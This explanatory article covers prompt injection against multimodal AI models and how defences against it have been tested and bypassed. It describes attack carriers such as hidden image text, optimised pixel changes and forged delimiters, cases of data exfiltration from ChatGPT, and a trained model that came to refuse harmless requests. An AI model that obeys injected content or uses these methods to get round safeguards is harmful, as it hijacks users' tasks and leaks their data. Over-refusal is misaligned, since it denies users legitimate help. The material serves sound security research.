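# How defences against prompt injection in multimodal AI models have been bypassed, and what this means for testing them

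## What prompt injection is and how an image can carry it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, in which the model follows content from a third party as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. The content might be on a web page, in an email, in a file or inside a picture. Multimodal models, which take images and sometimes sound as well as text, can be attacked through any of these.

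In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications, for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns, and prompt injection would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so few clear cases reach a public database. This may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had not yet put much effort in.

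### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a long document, and the document's author has added a line in the middle telling whoever summarises it to write in rhyme. A human assistant would see that the line is part of the document and write an ordinary summary, but a language model may well write the summary in rhyme. This is harmless, but the document's author has changed what the assistant did for somebody else, and could do the same with a harmful instruction.

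The software joins the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request and the document into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. It runs the same calculation on the request and the document.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and a database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, so the database cannot run the text whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model there is only ever a "next token". He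 concluded that developers may never fully fix prompt injection and should treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers.

Developers try to keep the parts of the sequence distinct by wrapping each in role tags, which label it as coming from the developer, the user, an outside tool or the model's own reasoning. They also train the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work in several models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity which tag a token was under. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

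They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI. When the tags were correct, the probe gave an average probability of 85 percent that the model's reasoning was reasoning, and when the researchers removed every tag, it gave 83 percent. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the figure was still 85 percent, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2 percent. The model's internal record of who was speaking depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the tags.

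The pattern also held in a larger test, which is stronger evidence than one chat about gardening. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that takes actions as well as writing text) leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70 percent where it measured the most.

Models do not obey every stray command. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, standard injections succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, against which they succeeded 26 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues think a model can resist an injection either by recognising that the text came from outside, which should work on any wording, or by recognising a familiar attack from its training, which should work only on similar attacks. They think current models mostly do the latter. If so, a test made up of well-known attacks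 will overstate the model's resistance to injection.

### Who attacks and who is harmed

These attacks normally involve a developer who builds the model or the application, a user who gives it a task, and an attacker. The attacks differ mostly in who does what to whom.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places an instruction in something the model will process while working for someone else, instead of prompting the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and listed possible harms, including stolen data, false summaries, links to scam sites and assistants that stop working. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains text, invisible to the user, that directs the agent to forward confidential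 messages to an outsider. The user may not notice that anything has happened. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that indirect injection in many cases harms the system's own user.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions, for instance to make a customer-service bot reveal its system prompt. Any harm is likely to fall on the developer.

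A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules, such as a rule against helping with weapons. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks, and many writers use "prompt injection" to cover jailbreaks too. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, insisted that the two are different (Willison, 2024).

The objection matters for testing because results on jailbreaks are weak evidence about injection. A jailbreak is an attempt to get something the model should refuse to anyone. An injected instruction can be an ordinary request, such as forwarding an email, that is wrong only because of who made it. A model that is very good at refusing dangerous requests could therefore still be easy to hijack.

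### How a picture reaches the model

Visual prompt injection is prompt injection through an image or the rendered appearance of a page. It works because of how multimodal models turn pictures into something a language model can use, though the process varies between designs.

The software resizes the image to dimensions that the model accepts. This can remove fine detail, and the resized image differs slightly from the one the user saw.

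It then cuts the image into small square patches. A 336 by 336 pixel image cut into squares 14 pixels wide gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches.

A component called an encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The vectors represent what is in each patch, including the shapes of any letters, and how the patch relates to the rest of the picture.

Finally, the system merges the image vectors with the vectors for the text. In many models this means converting them to the same format as word vectors and placing them in the same sequence, next to the user's request. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the process in three lines. For each input X<sub>i</sub> (a picture, say, or a piece of text) there is an encoder E<sub>i</sub>, a fusion step f combines the results, and a decoder g produces the answer Y:

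Z<sub>i</sub> = E<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>)

Z<sub>joint</sub> = f(Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>n</sub>)

Y = g(Z<sub>joint</sub>)

The model's answer depends on the joint representation, which already mixes picture and text, so nothing separates instructions from data here either. Developers also want their models to read writing in pictures, because users send them receipts, road signs and screenshots, and the same ability lets the models read instructions written in an image.

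A filter that checks only text, such as the user's message or the text of a web page, misses writing inside an image because that writing starts as pixel values, becomes vectors, and never reaches the filter as characters. Jain and colleagues describe injection through images as a way around text-only filtering and moderation. A developer can add software that transcribes the writing in an image and passes it to the filter, but this covers only the writing that the software finds.

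Getting an instruction past a filter doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, though, and putting the instruction in an image may not make it more effective. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compares the same adversarial text in typed form and as an image. It subtracts the success rate for text from the success rate for images, so a negative result means that the typed version works better. It tests four models with their outer guardrails switched off, mostly using jailbreak prompts, so its results are more relevant to how models respond to writing in images than to third-party hijacking.

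### What an image can carry

The simplest way for an image to carry an injection is in writing that people can read, such as a sign, caption or label. Researchers have long called this a typographic attack. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models as so sensitive to visible words that writing in a scene can outweigh what the scene shows. Making models better at reading text will not prevent this, because the attack depends on the model reading correctly.

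An image can also carry text that people overlook because it is too faint, too small or too far from where they are looking. The model receives the whole image as numbers, which may still contain differences that a person would never notice. The user loses the chance to spot the problem, which removes any protection that human supervision gave.

With optimised pixel changes, the attacker uses a computer search to find many tiny adjustments to an image's pixels that together push the model towards a chosen output. The model receives X + δ, where X is the original image and δ is the change. The attacker keeps the size of δ below a small limit ε so that the picture looks the same to a person. The changes contain no writing, so transcription software has nothing to transcribe. The search is easiest for someone who has the model's internal workings, but changes computed on one model sometimes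 work on another.

A defence that works well against one of these carriers can be useless against the others. Software that transcribes text in images may catch a printed sign, will probably miss some faint writing, and cannot catch a pixel change. A claim that a product resists "image attacks" therefore means little unless readers know which kind the testers used.

### Defences and the numbers that describe them

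There are a few kinds of defence. Prompt wording marks outside content as untrusted, or tells the model to ignore any instructions in it. Training rewards the model for sticking to the user's task when it encounters an injected instruction. Detectors are separate models or rules that flag suspected injections before the main model acts on them. Action checks block what the model is about to do, or ask the user about it, if it does not fit the task. Restricted permissions keep sensitive data and powerful tools out of the model's reach.

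Prompt wording, training and detectors make injections less likely to succeed, while action checks and restricted permissions mostly limit the damage when one does. David C trusts limits that do not rely on a language model's judgement more than those that do, and OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary.

Defences are usually measured by their attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches their goal. The two shares can be very different. If each attempt has a chance p of working and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With a 1 percent chance per attempt and 100 attempts, that is about 63 percent. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are rarely independent, but an attacker could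 probably break a system in an afternoon even if its reported attack success rate is 1 percent.

Anthropic's results for its Claude browser extension show how much detail a reader needs to interpret an attack success rate. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. It succeeded in 8.0 percent of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and in 1.4 percent when the company's improved safeguards were added. These safeguards are protections around the model, separate from its own trained resistance. Both figures are shares of attacks, so they don't show in how many environments at least one attack succeeded. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1 percent still represents meaningful risk.

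The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly flags or blocks. Without it, an attack success rate can be close to meaningless, because a detector that blocks everything stops every attack. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an agent that opens 1,000 harmless pages would be wrongly blocked about ten times. Anthropic didn't give a false alarm rate with its 1.4 percent attack success rate.

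Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each change to an input affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues catalogued, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 assumed white-box access, and the rest assumed partial or mixed access. Black-box access is the realistic assumption for an outsider attacking a commercial product, while white-box access gives a better idea of the worst case.

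Evaluations also differ in whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static evaluation uses a fixed set of attacks prepared without regard to the defence under test. It takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and it allows fair comparisons between systems. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, as a real attacker presumably would. NIST recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, but says they often don't because it is difficult and takes time. As a result, according to NIST, new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries an attack that their designers had not foreseen.

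## 2013 to 2023: broken image-classifier defences and the first injected images

Researchers had been trying to defend neural networks against hostile inputs for almost a decade before prompt injection was named. They worked mostly on image classifiers, which take a picture and output a label such as "panda". Many of the defences they published looked strong but failed when somebody attacked them more carefully. This is largely why security researchers distrust low attack success rates today.

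### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled correctly, and searched by computer for small pixel changes that would make it choose another label. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although people could barely see any change. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The search worked on every picture and network they tried. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used a similar search against several other common kinds of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013).

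Random noise does much less harm than changes tuned to the network. In a test on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, yet a network still classified 51 percent of them correctly. Tuned changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. A network can therefore classify blurry or grainy images well and still be easy to attack.

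The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different pictures. The rate ranged from 2 to 87 percent across pairs of digit-reading networks.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If x is the picture, w is the list of weights and η is the change that the attacker adds, then

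w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, which is too little to see. The attacker does the most damage by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values, so about 150,000 tiny changes all raise the score. Random noise raises the score at some values and lowers it at others, so its effects mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like this to have the same weakness.

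They also tried adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. It cut one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. But they tested the network with the same quick attack method they had used in training, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other attacks.

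### Ten detectors in 2017

Since it was hard to get networks to label altered images correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject the images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker who didn't know there was a detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it worked but not its exact parameters.

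The fully informed attacker beat all ten methods. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. Using a stronger attack than the original papers had, Carlini and Wagner also found that six methods were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them.

One of the ten came from Grosse and colleagues, who trained a network to assign adversarial images to an extra class. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5 percent of attacks aimed at the undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger than the undefended network required. On small colour photographs, the method caught 70 percent of attacks but also flagged 40 percent of harmless images.

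Carlini and Wagner's attempt on another detector is perhaps more worrying for anyone who has to judge a test. This detector runs the same picture through a network many times, switching off random parts of the network, and flags the picture if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60 percent of the pictures produced by the first attack they designed for it. If they had stopped there, they could have honestly reported that the defence had held up fairly well against an adaptive attack. Instead they investigated why the attack had failed, found that their search was using a badly chosen objective, and changed it. The new attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. They still thought this was the best of the ten detectors, because fooling it required changes about five times larger on colour photographs, although people couldn't see those changes either.

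The least effective methods used a second neural network to detect attacks on the first. It isn't surprising that an attacker who can fool one network can fool two. Combining several defences didn't help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks that beat combinations of detectors about as easily as they beat the individual detectors.

Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to publish false alarm rates, and suggested reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless images.

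### Obfuscated gradients

Most of these attacks rely on gradients. A gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error, and roughly how much difference a small change would make. The attacker changes the picture slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats.

A defence can stop this climber by flattening the hill, so that there are no wrong answers nearby to find. It can also leave the hill where it is and make the slope impossible to feel. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that many defences had done the latter. They called the effect "obfuscated gradients" and found that it arises in three ways:

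- Shattered gradients come from steps such as rounding, where a small change to the input makes either no difference or a sudden jump.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness. If the defence resizes each picture at random, a slope calculated on one run may be wrong on the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of repeated calculation, which shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it enormous.

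In all these cases, a standard attack fails to find the misleading images, so the researchers who run it measure high accuracy. The images still exist, and an attacker can look for them in other ways. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that broke the gradient with smooth approximations, averaged gradients over many random runs, or restated the problem to avoid the long calculation.

Athalye and colleagues applied this to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They included the defences that claimed to withstand white-box attackers, but not those with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. They released their results in February 2018, before the conference took place.

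One of the six defences resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8 percent accuracy, and they said an attack covering a wider range of random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero. Another of the six converted pixel values into a coarse code. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues retested it and found 30 percent, lower than with adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that attack.

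Adversarial training on its own did survive. In the version that Athalye and colleagues tested, the developer looks for network parameters θ that solve

min<sub>θ</sub> E [ max<sub>δ</sub> ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here ℓ is the network's error on picture x with correct label y, and δ is any change within the permitted size. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce the average damage. The network still labelled 47 percent of small colour photographs correctly under attack, and the retest didn't contradict its designers' claims. That is better than zero, but the attacker still succeeds about half the time, and the defence applies only to changes of the size and kind used in training.

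Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. An attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't, so if the black-box attack works better, the defence is probably hiding the gradient. An attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed, because they could replace it with a different picture, so if this attack fails, the attack itself is faulty.

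Their main rule was that anyone who proposes a defence must try an adaptive attack on it. They defined this as an attack made after the defence is final, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the stated threat model (what the attacker can see and do). If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. The threat model shouldn't artificially cap the attacker's computing time, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

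They also recommended scoring a defence by the best attack on each picture. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone would leave it with 50 percent accuracy, but an attacker who can try both would fool it on every picture.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Researchers took much of this advice. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and got past every one. Most of the thirteen left the classifier no more accurate under attack than an undefended or baseline model.

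Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail. But they chose the defences before they knew the results and reported on all of them. They also sent their findings to the designers, and the designers of all but one defence replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

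The retest needed no new technical tools, and its attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. The designers had often reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for their own defence. Others had searched using an objective that didn't really correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search could have failed. One defence deliberately scrambled gradients, two years after Athalye and colleagues had explained why this doesn't work.

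Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defence. So when a paper describes its attacks as "adaptive", readers still need to know who attacked, how hard they tried, and what they did when their early attempts failed. Designers who test their own defence also have to try seriously to break something they hope will work, even though a half-hearted attempt would make it look stronger.

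This history is a limited guide to prompt injection. All thirteen defences claimed to resist attackers with full access to the model, which outsiders attacking a commercial product usually lack. The attacks also made small changes to pictures, whereas someone writing an injection can write anything, which probably makes the defender's job harder. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and argue that researchers forgot the lessons from image classifiers when they turned to language models.

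### Pictures with words on them

In 2021 a much cruder attack on image models appeared. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with written descriptions, had also learned to recognise written words in them. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found parts of the network that responded both to a thing and to its written name. To see whether a wrong label was enough to fool CLIP, they put a handwritten "iPod" note on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

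The researchers used software to print words over 1,000 photographs and counted an attack as successful if CLIP's top choice became the label they wanted. The best attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time and covered about 7 percent of the pixels. Others did much worse, including one that succeeded only 36 percent of the time, so success depended heavily on the word and the label.

*Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, points out that the attack needs only pen and paper. Goh and colleagues thought a six-year-old could do it. CLIP was no safer from the older kind of attack. *Pixels still beat text*, a response to OpenAI's work, describes small pixel changes that flipped CLIP's labels very easily.

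These were recognition errors, and nobody had yet injected an instruction. CLIP could only match pictures to descriptions, so a misleading note could at most make it choose the wrong description. The danger grew when developers connected image encoders like CLIP's to language models that follow written instructions.

### Prompt injection gets a name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to output a silly phrase instead, and GPT-3 output the phrase. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained why the trick was a security problem. Developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, so any user could try to override those instructions.

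Within days, people got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to reveal its instructions and post a threat against the president. The bot used GPT-3 to write cheerful replies to posts about remote work.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published a more systematic study, *Ignore Previous Prompt*, that November. They distinguished "goal hijacking", making the model print a phrase the attacker has chosen instead of its proper output, from "prompt leaking", making it reveal the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten attacks did both. They also found that more capable models were easier to attack, perhaps because those models were better at following instructions of any kind. Because GPT-3's answers vary from one run to the next, an attacker whose attempt fails can try again.

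### The first defences and why they failed

The obvious defence was to warn the model. In his translation prompt, Goodside warned GPT-3 that the text might contain tricks and told it to ignore them, but it still printed the silly phrase. Nasr and colleagues describe an even simpler version from the early days of ChatGPT-style products, in which developers added a short line to switch a feature off and attackers learned to undo this with a line of their own.

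These counter-instructions work because a warning is more text in the same sequence as the attack. The warning may make the model less likely to obey the attack, but an attacker who guesses that it is there can write something to cancel it. The developer has to write the warning in advance, so the attacker can try different counter-instructions until one works.

Another idea was to mark where the outside text begins and ends, using quotation marks or other delimiters. Goodside suggested a format that put the text to be translated inside quotation marks, and it worked on his example. Brian Mastenbrook soon got past it with a passage that imitated the format, so that the quoted text seemed to have ended and a new request seemed to have begun. Language models use delimiters only as clues about what comes next, whereas databases enforce them. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language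 Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Perez and Ribeiro had noticed that models were very sensitive to such characters. Attackers could therefore use them too.

Willison at first hoped that developers could send instructions and data to the model through separate fields, as they do to prevent SQL injection. A reader told him that OpenAI already had such a model, and that injections in its data field still worked. By April 2023 he thought this solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the language models of the time.

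Developers also tried repeating the user's request after the outside text, so that the real task came last. This helps against injections that make the model drop the user's task, but it helps little when the injection presents the attacker's task as a step required to complete the user's. Nasr and colleagues explain that putting more emphasis on the user's task leaves that kind of attack intact.

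Some people suggested using a second AI prompt to check for injections. Marco Buono showed that the text being checked could include a message to the checker that made it report that nothing was wrong. In a post that month, Willison argued against solving AI security problems with more AI, and in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) he said he had no reliable fix.

Most of these defences were bypassed in single examples that people posted online. The examples were enough to show that none of these defences could be treated as a guarantee, but not how often they failed. Some may still have reduced the number of successful attacks, but nobody had yet measured that properly. Researchers were also starting to train models to resist attacks. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) reports work from 2022 that did this and extended Perez and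 Ribeiro's attacks to more models.

### The first injected images

In most of the 2022 examples, the attacker typed instructions directly into the product. In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that indirect injection, where the attacker puts instructions in content the model will retrieve, also worked on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Once models could also process images, attackers could put the instructions in those.

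*The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) points out that an attacker can change an image's pixel values slightly without anyone noticing, but can't make such an invisible change to a sentence, because text consists of separate symbols. The methods that researchers had developed to attack image classifiers were therefore ready to use on multimodal models.

In July 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues computed small changes to images and audio clips so that a model would follow instructions encoded in them, as Jica, Verberne and colleagues describe in *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026). When an unsuspecting user asked an ordinary question about the image or recording, the model gave an answer the attacker had chosen, or carried on the rest of the conversation as the attacker wished. Bagdasaryan and colleagues presented only a handful of examples on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, which showed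 that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

Two months later, Bailey and colleagues measured how reliably such attacks worked. They optimised images to control a model's behaviour while it runs, which they called "image hijacks", and tested them on LLaVA, which uses CLIP to process pictures. The images could make LLaVA output specific text, leak information from the conversation, or ignore its safety training, and each kind of attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. However, they had full access to LLaVA's parameters, which nobody outside OpenAI had for the models behind ChatGPT.

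Attackers soon showed that they didn't need such access. OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could see images, in the autumn of 2023, and by mid-October people were posting pictures that hijacked it with ordinary writing. Goodside made one that looked like a blank white square but contained off-white text, which made ChatGPT mention a sale at a cosmetics shop when a user asked about the picture. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed an image that made ChatGPT send details of the conversation to an outside server. These were again single demonstrations without success rates, but they worked on a product in public use, and neither required any computation on pixels.

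OpenAI had anticipated part of this problem in its system card for GPT-4V, published in September. A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's testers had turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots, and the company acknowledged that software which searches text for jailbreaks can't find them in an image, so it would have to rely on the model itself. An early version of GPT-4V had complied with a screenshot jailbreak that the released version refused. But these tests covered jailbreaks, and Goodside's picture asked for nothing harmful. To resist it, GPT-4V would have had to notice that the request came from the picture rather than from the user.

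## 2024 to early 2025: defences with low reported attack rates meet attackers who adapt

By 2024 developers were connecting language models to email accounts, web browsers and payment systems, so a hijacked model could do more than produce unwanted text. Researchers responded with defences that went well beyond a warning in the prompt, and they often reported attack success rates close to zero. Within about a year, other people had adapted their attacks to how several of these defences worked, and achieved much higher success rates.

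### Spotlighting

Microsoft's spotlighting defence marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. In each one, software changes the outside text before the model reads it, and the system prompt includes an explanation of the change and an instruction not to obey anything in that text. Delimiting puts a marker at the start and end of the text. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, for instance by replacing every space with a caret. Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

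Hines and colleagues tested these defences on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing a variation of one simple attack that told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the model's answer. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, roughly 60 percent of attacks succeeded. Delimiters cut that rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rate was 8 percent with datamarking and 1.8 percent with encoding.

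Hines and colleagues report that spotlighting reduces attack success from over 50 percent to below 2 percent. Only encoding achieved this for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they advise against using it with that model, which makes too many mistakes when reading encoded text. GPT-4 reads encoded text well, and the attack success rate against it was 1 percent even with datamarking.

"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" doesn't test an adaptive attack, but it discusses what one might look like. It doesn't recommend delimiters, because an attacker can imitate them. For datamarking, it suggests choosing a new random marker each time. An attacker has a 1 in N<sup>k</sup> chance of guessing a marker of k characters drawn from a set of N. This keeps the marker secret, but an attacker may not need to know it if the model follows instructions in marked text.

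Hines and colleagues also put a few worked examples of attacks in the prompt, which cut the attack success rate to below 5 percent. They distrusted the result because the examples and the test attacks came from the same set of known techniques.

It isn't clear why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, reports that one version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's key phrases. If so, the marks help more by garbling the attack than by showing the model where the text came from, and a model that is better at reading marked text might be easier to attack through it.

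### The instruction hierarchy

Spotlighting leaves the model unchanged, whereas Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained one of OpenAI's models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool results, such as those from a web search.

Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict. For example, a developer's car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to.

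The researchers made training examples of instructions that fit together and instructions that conflict. For the first kind, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second kind, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked ones. They also trained another model to write injections into search results, rewarding it whenever it fooled its target. They used a simpler rule for web pages, treating every instruction there as one to ignore.

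The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version fine-tuned without them. Robustness improved by up to 63 percent, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. It improved by up to 34 percent against kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks.

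The attacks in these tests were all fixed in advance, and many were jailbreaks or attempts to extract a password, so the headline figures are weak evidence of how well a defence would stop a web page from hijacking an agent. Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would probably still work.

### StruQ

Willison had hoped in 2022 that developers could send instructions and data to a model through separate fields. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this in *StruQ*. Software called the front end takes the developer's instruction and the data separately and joins them using separators made of reserved tokens. It repeatedly deletes any text in the data that would produce these tokens until none remains.

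An attacker therefore can't forge the separators the way Mastenbrook forged quotation marks. But the model still receives a single sequence, so it has to learn what the separators mean. Chen and colleagues left half of a standard set of training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a stray instruction to the data in each example that had any, and kept the original answer as the correct one, so that the model learned to ignore instructions in the data.

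Tests of StruQ used two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and 208 examples with injections that tried to make the model print a particular word. The best handwritten attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against the undefended models, but none succeeded more than 2 percent of the time against StruQ. Automated attacks were more successful. Injections that a second language model wrote and refined succeeded 9 percent of the time against Llama and 36 percent against Mistral. GCG, which uses gradients to search for a disruptive string of tokens and requires full access to the model, succeeded 58 percent of the time against Llama and 56 percent against Mistral.

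Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack specifically against StruQ, using separators similar to the real ones. It succeeded at most 1 percent of the time, far less often than GCG, which other researchers had developed for jailbreaks. If Chen and colleagues had reported only their own attack, StruQ would have looked very hard to attack successfully.

### SecAlign

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same lead author, traced StruQ's weakness to what its training rewards. That training makes the right answer more likely but never shows the model a wrong one. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so making one more likely does little to reduce the probability of any other particular answer.

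SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers. Each example has an input x that contains an injection, a good answer y<sub>w</sub> that responds to the real instruction, and a bad answer y<sub>l</sub> that responds to the injected one. Nobody has to write these by hand. The injected instruction comes from another example in an existing training set, and the correct answer to that example serves as the bad answer here. Training then minimises

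L = −log σ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x)] )

π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely than it was before this training, or when the bad answer becomes less likely.

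The strongest attack Chen and colleagues tried on each model succeeded 89 percent of the time against undefended Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97 percent against undefended Llama3-8B-Instruct. These rates fell to 27 and 45 percent with StruQ, and to 1 and 8 percent with SecAlign. Handwritten attacks in the main tests failed every time.

Attacks succeeded more often in some of their other tests. GCG succeeded 15 percent of the time against Llama-7B, an older model that they had trained with SecAlign. On a different test set, a simple handwritten attack succeeded against Llama3-8B-Instruct 6.5 percent of the time when it came at the end of a document and 11 percent when it came at the start. The injection always came at the end in SecAlign's training examples, so the model had probably learned something about where injections usually appear as well as how to treat them.

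GCG takes more than half an hour per example, which is too slow to generate attacks during training, as adversarial training does for image classifiers. SecAlign therefore trains on simple injections prepared beforehand. This helped even against GCG, which is impressive, but the model was never trained on attacks designed to beat it. Other researchers later tested StruQ and SecAlign with stronger attacks, in *May I have your Attention?* (2025) and in the retest of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues that October.

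### How text detectors work

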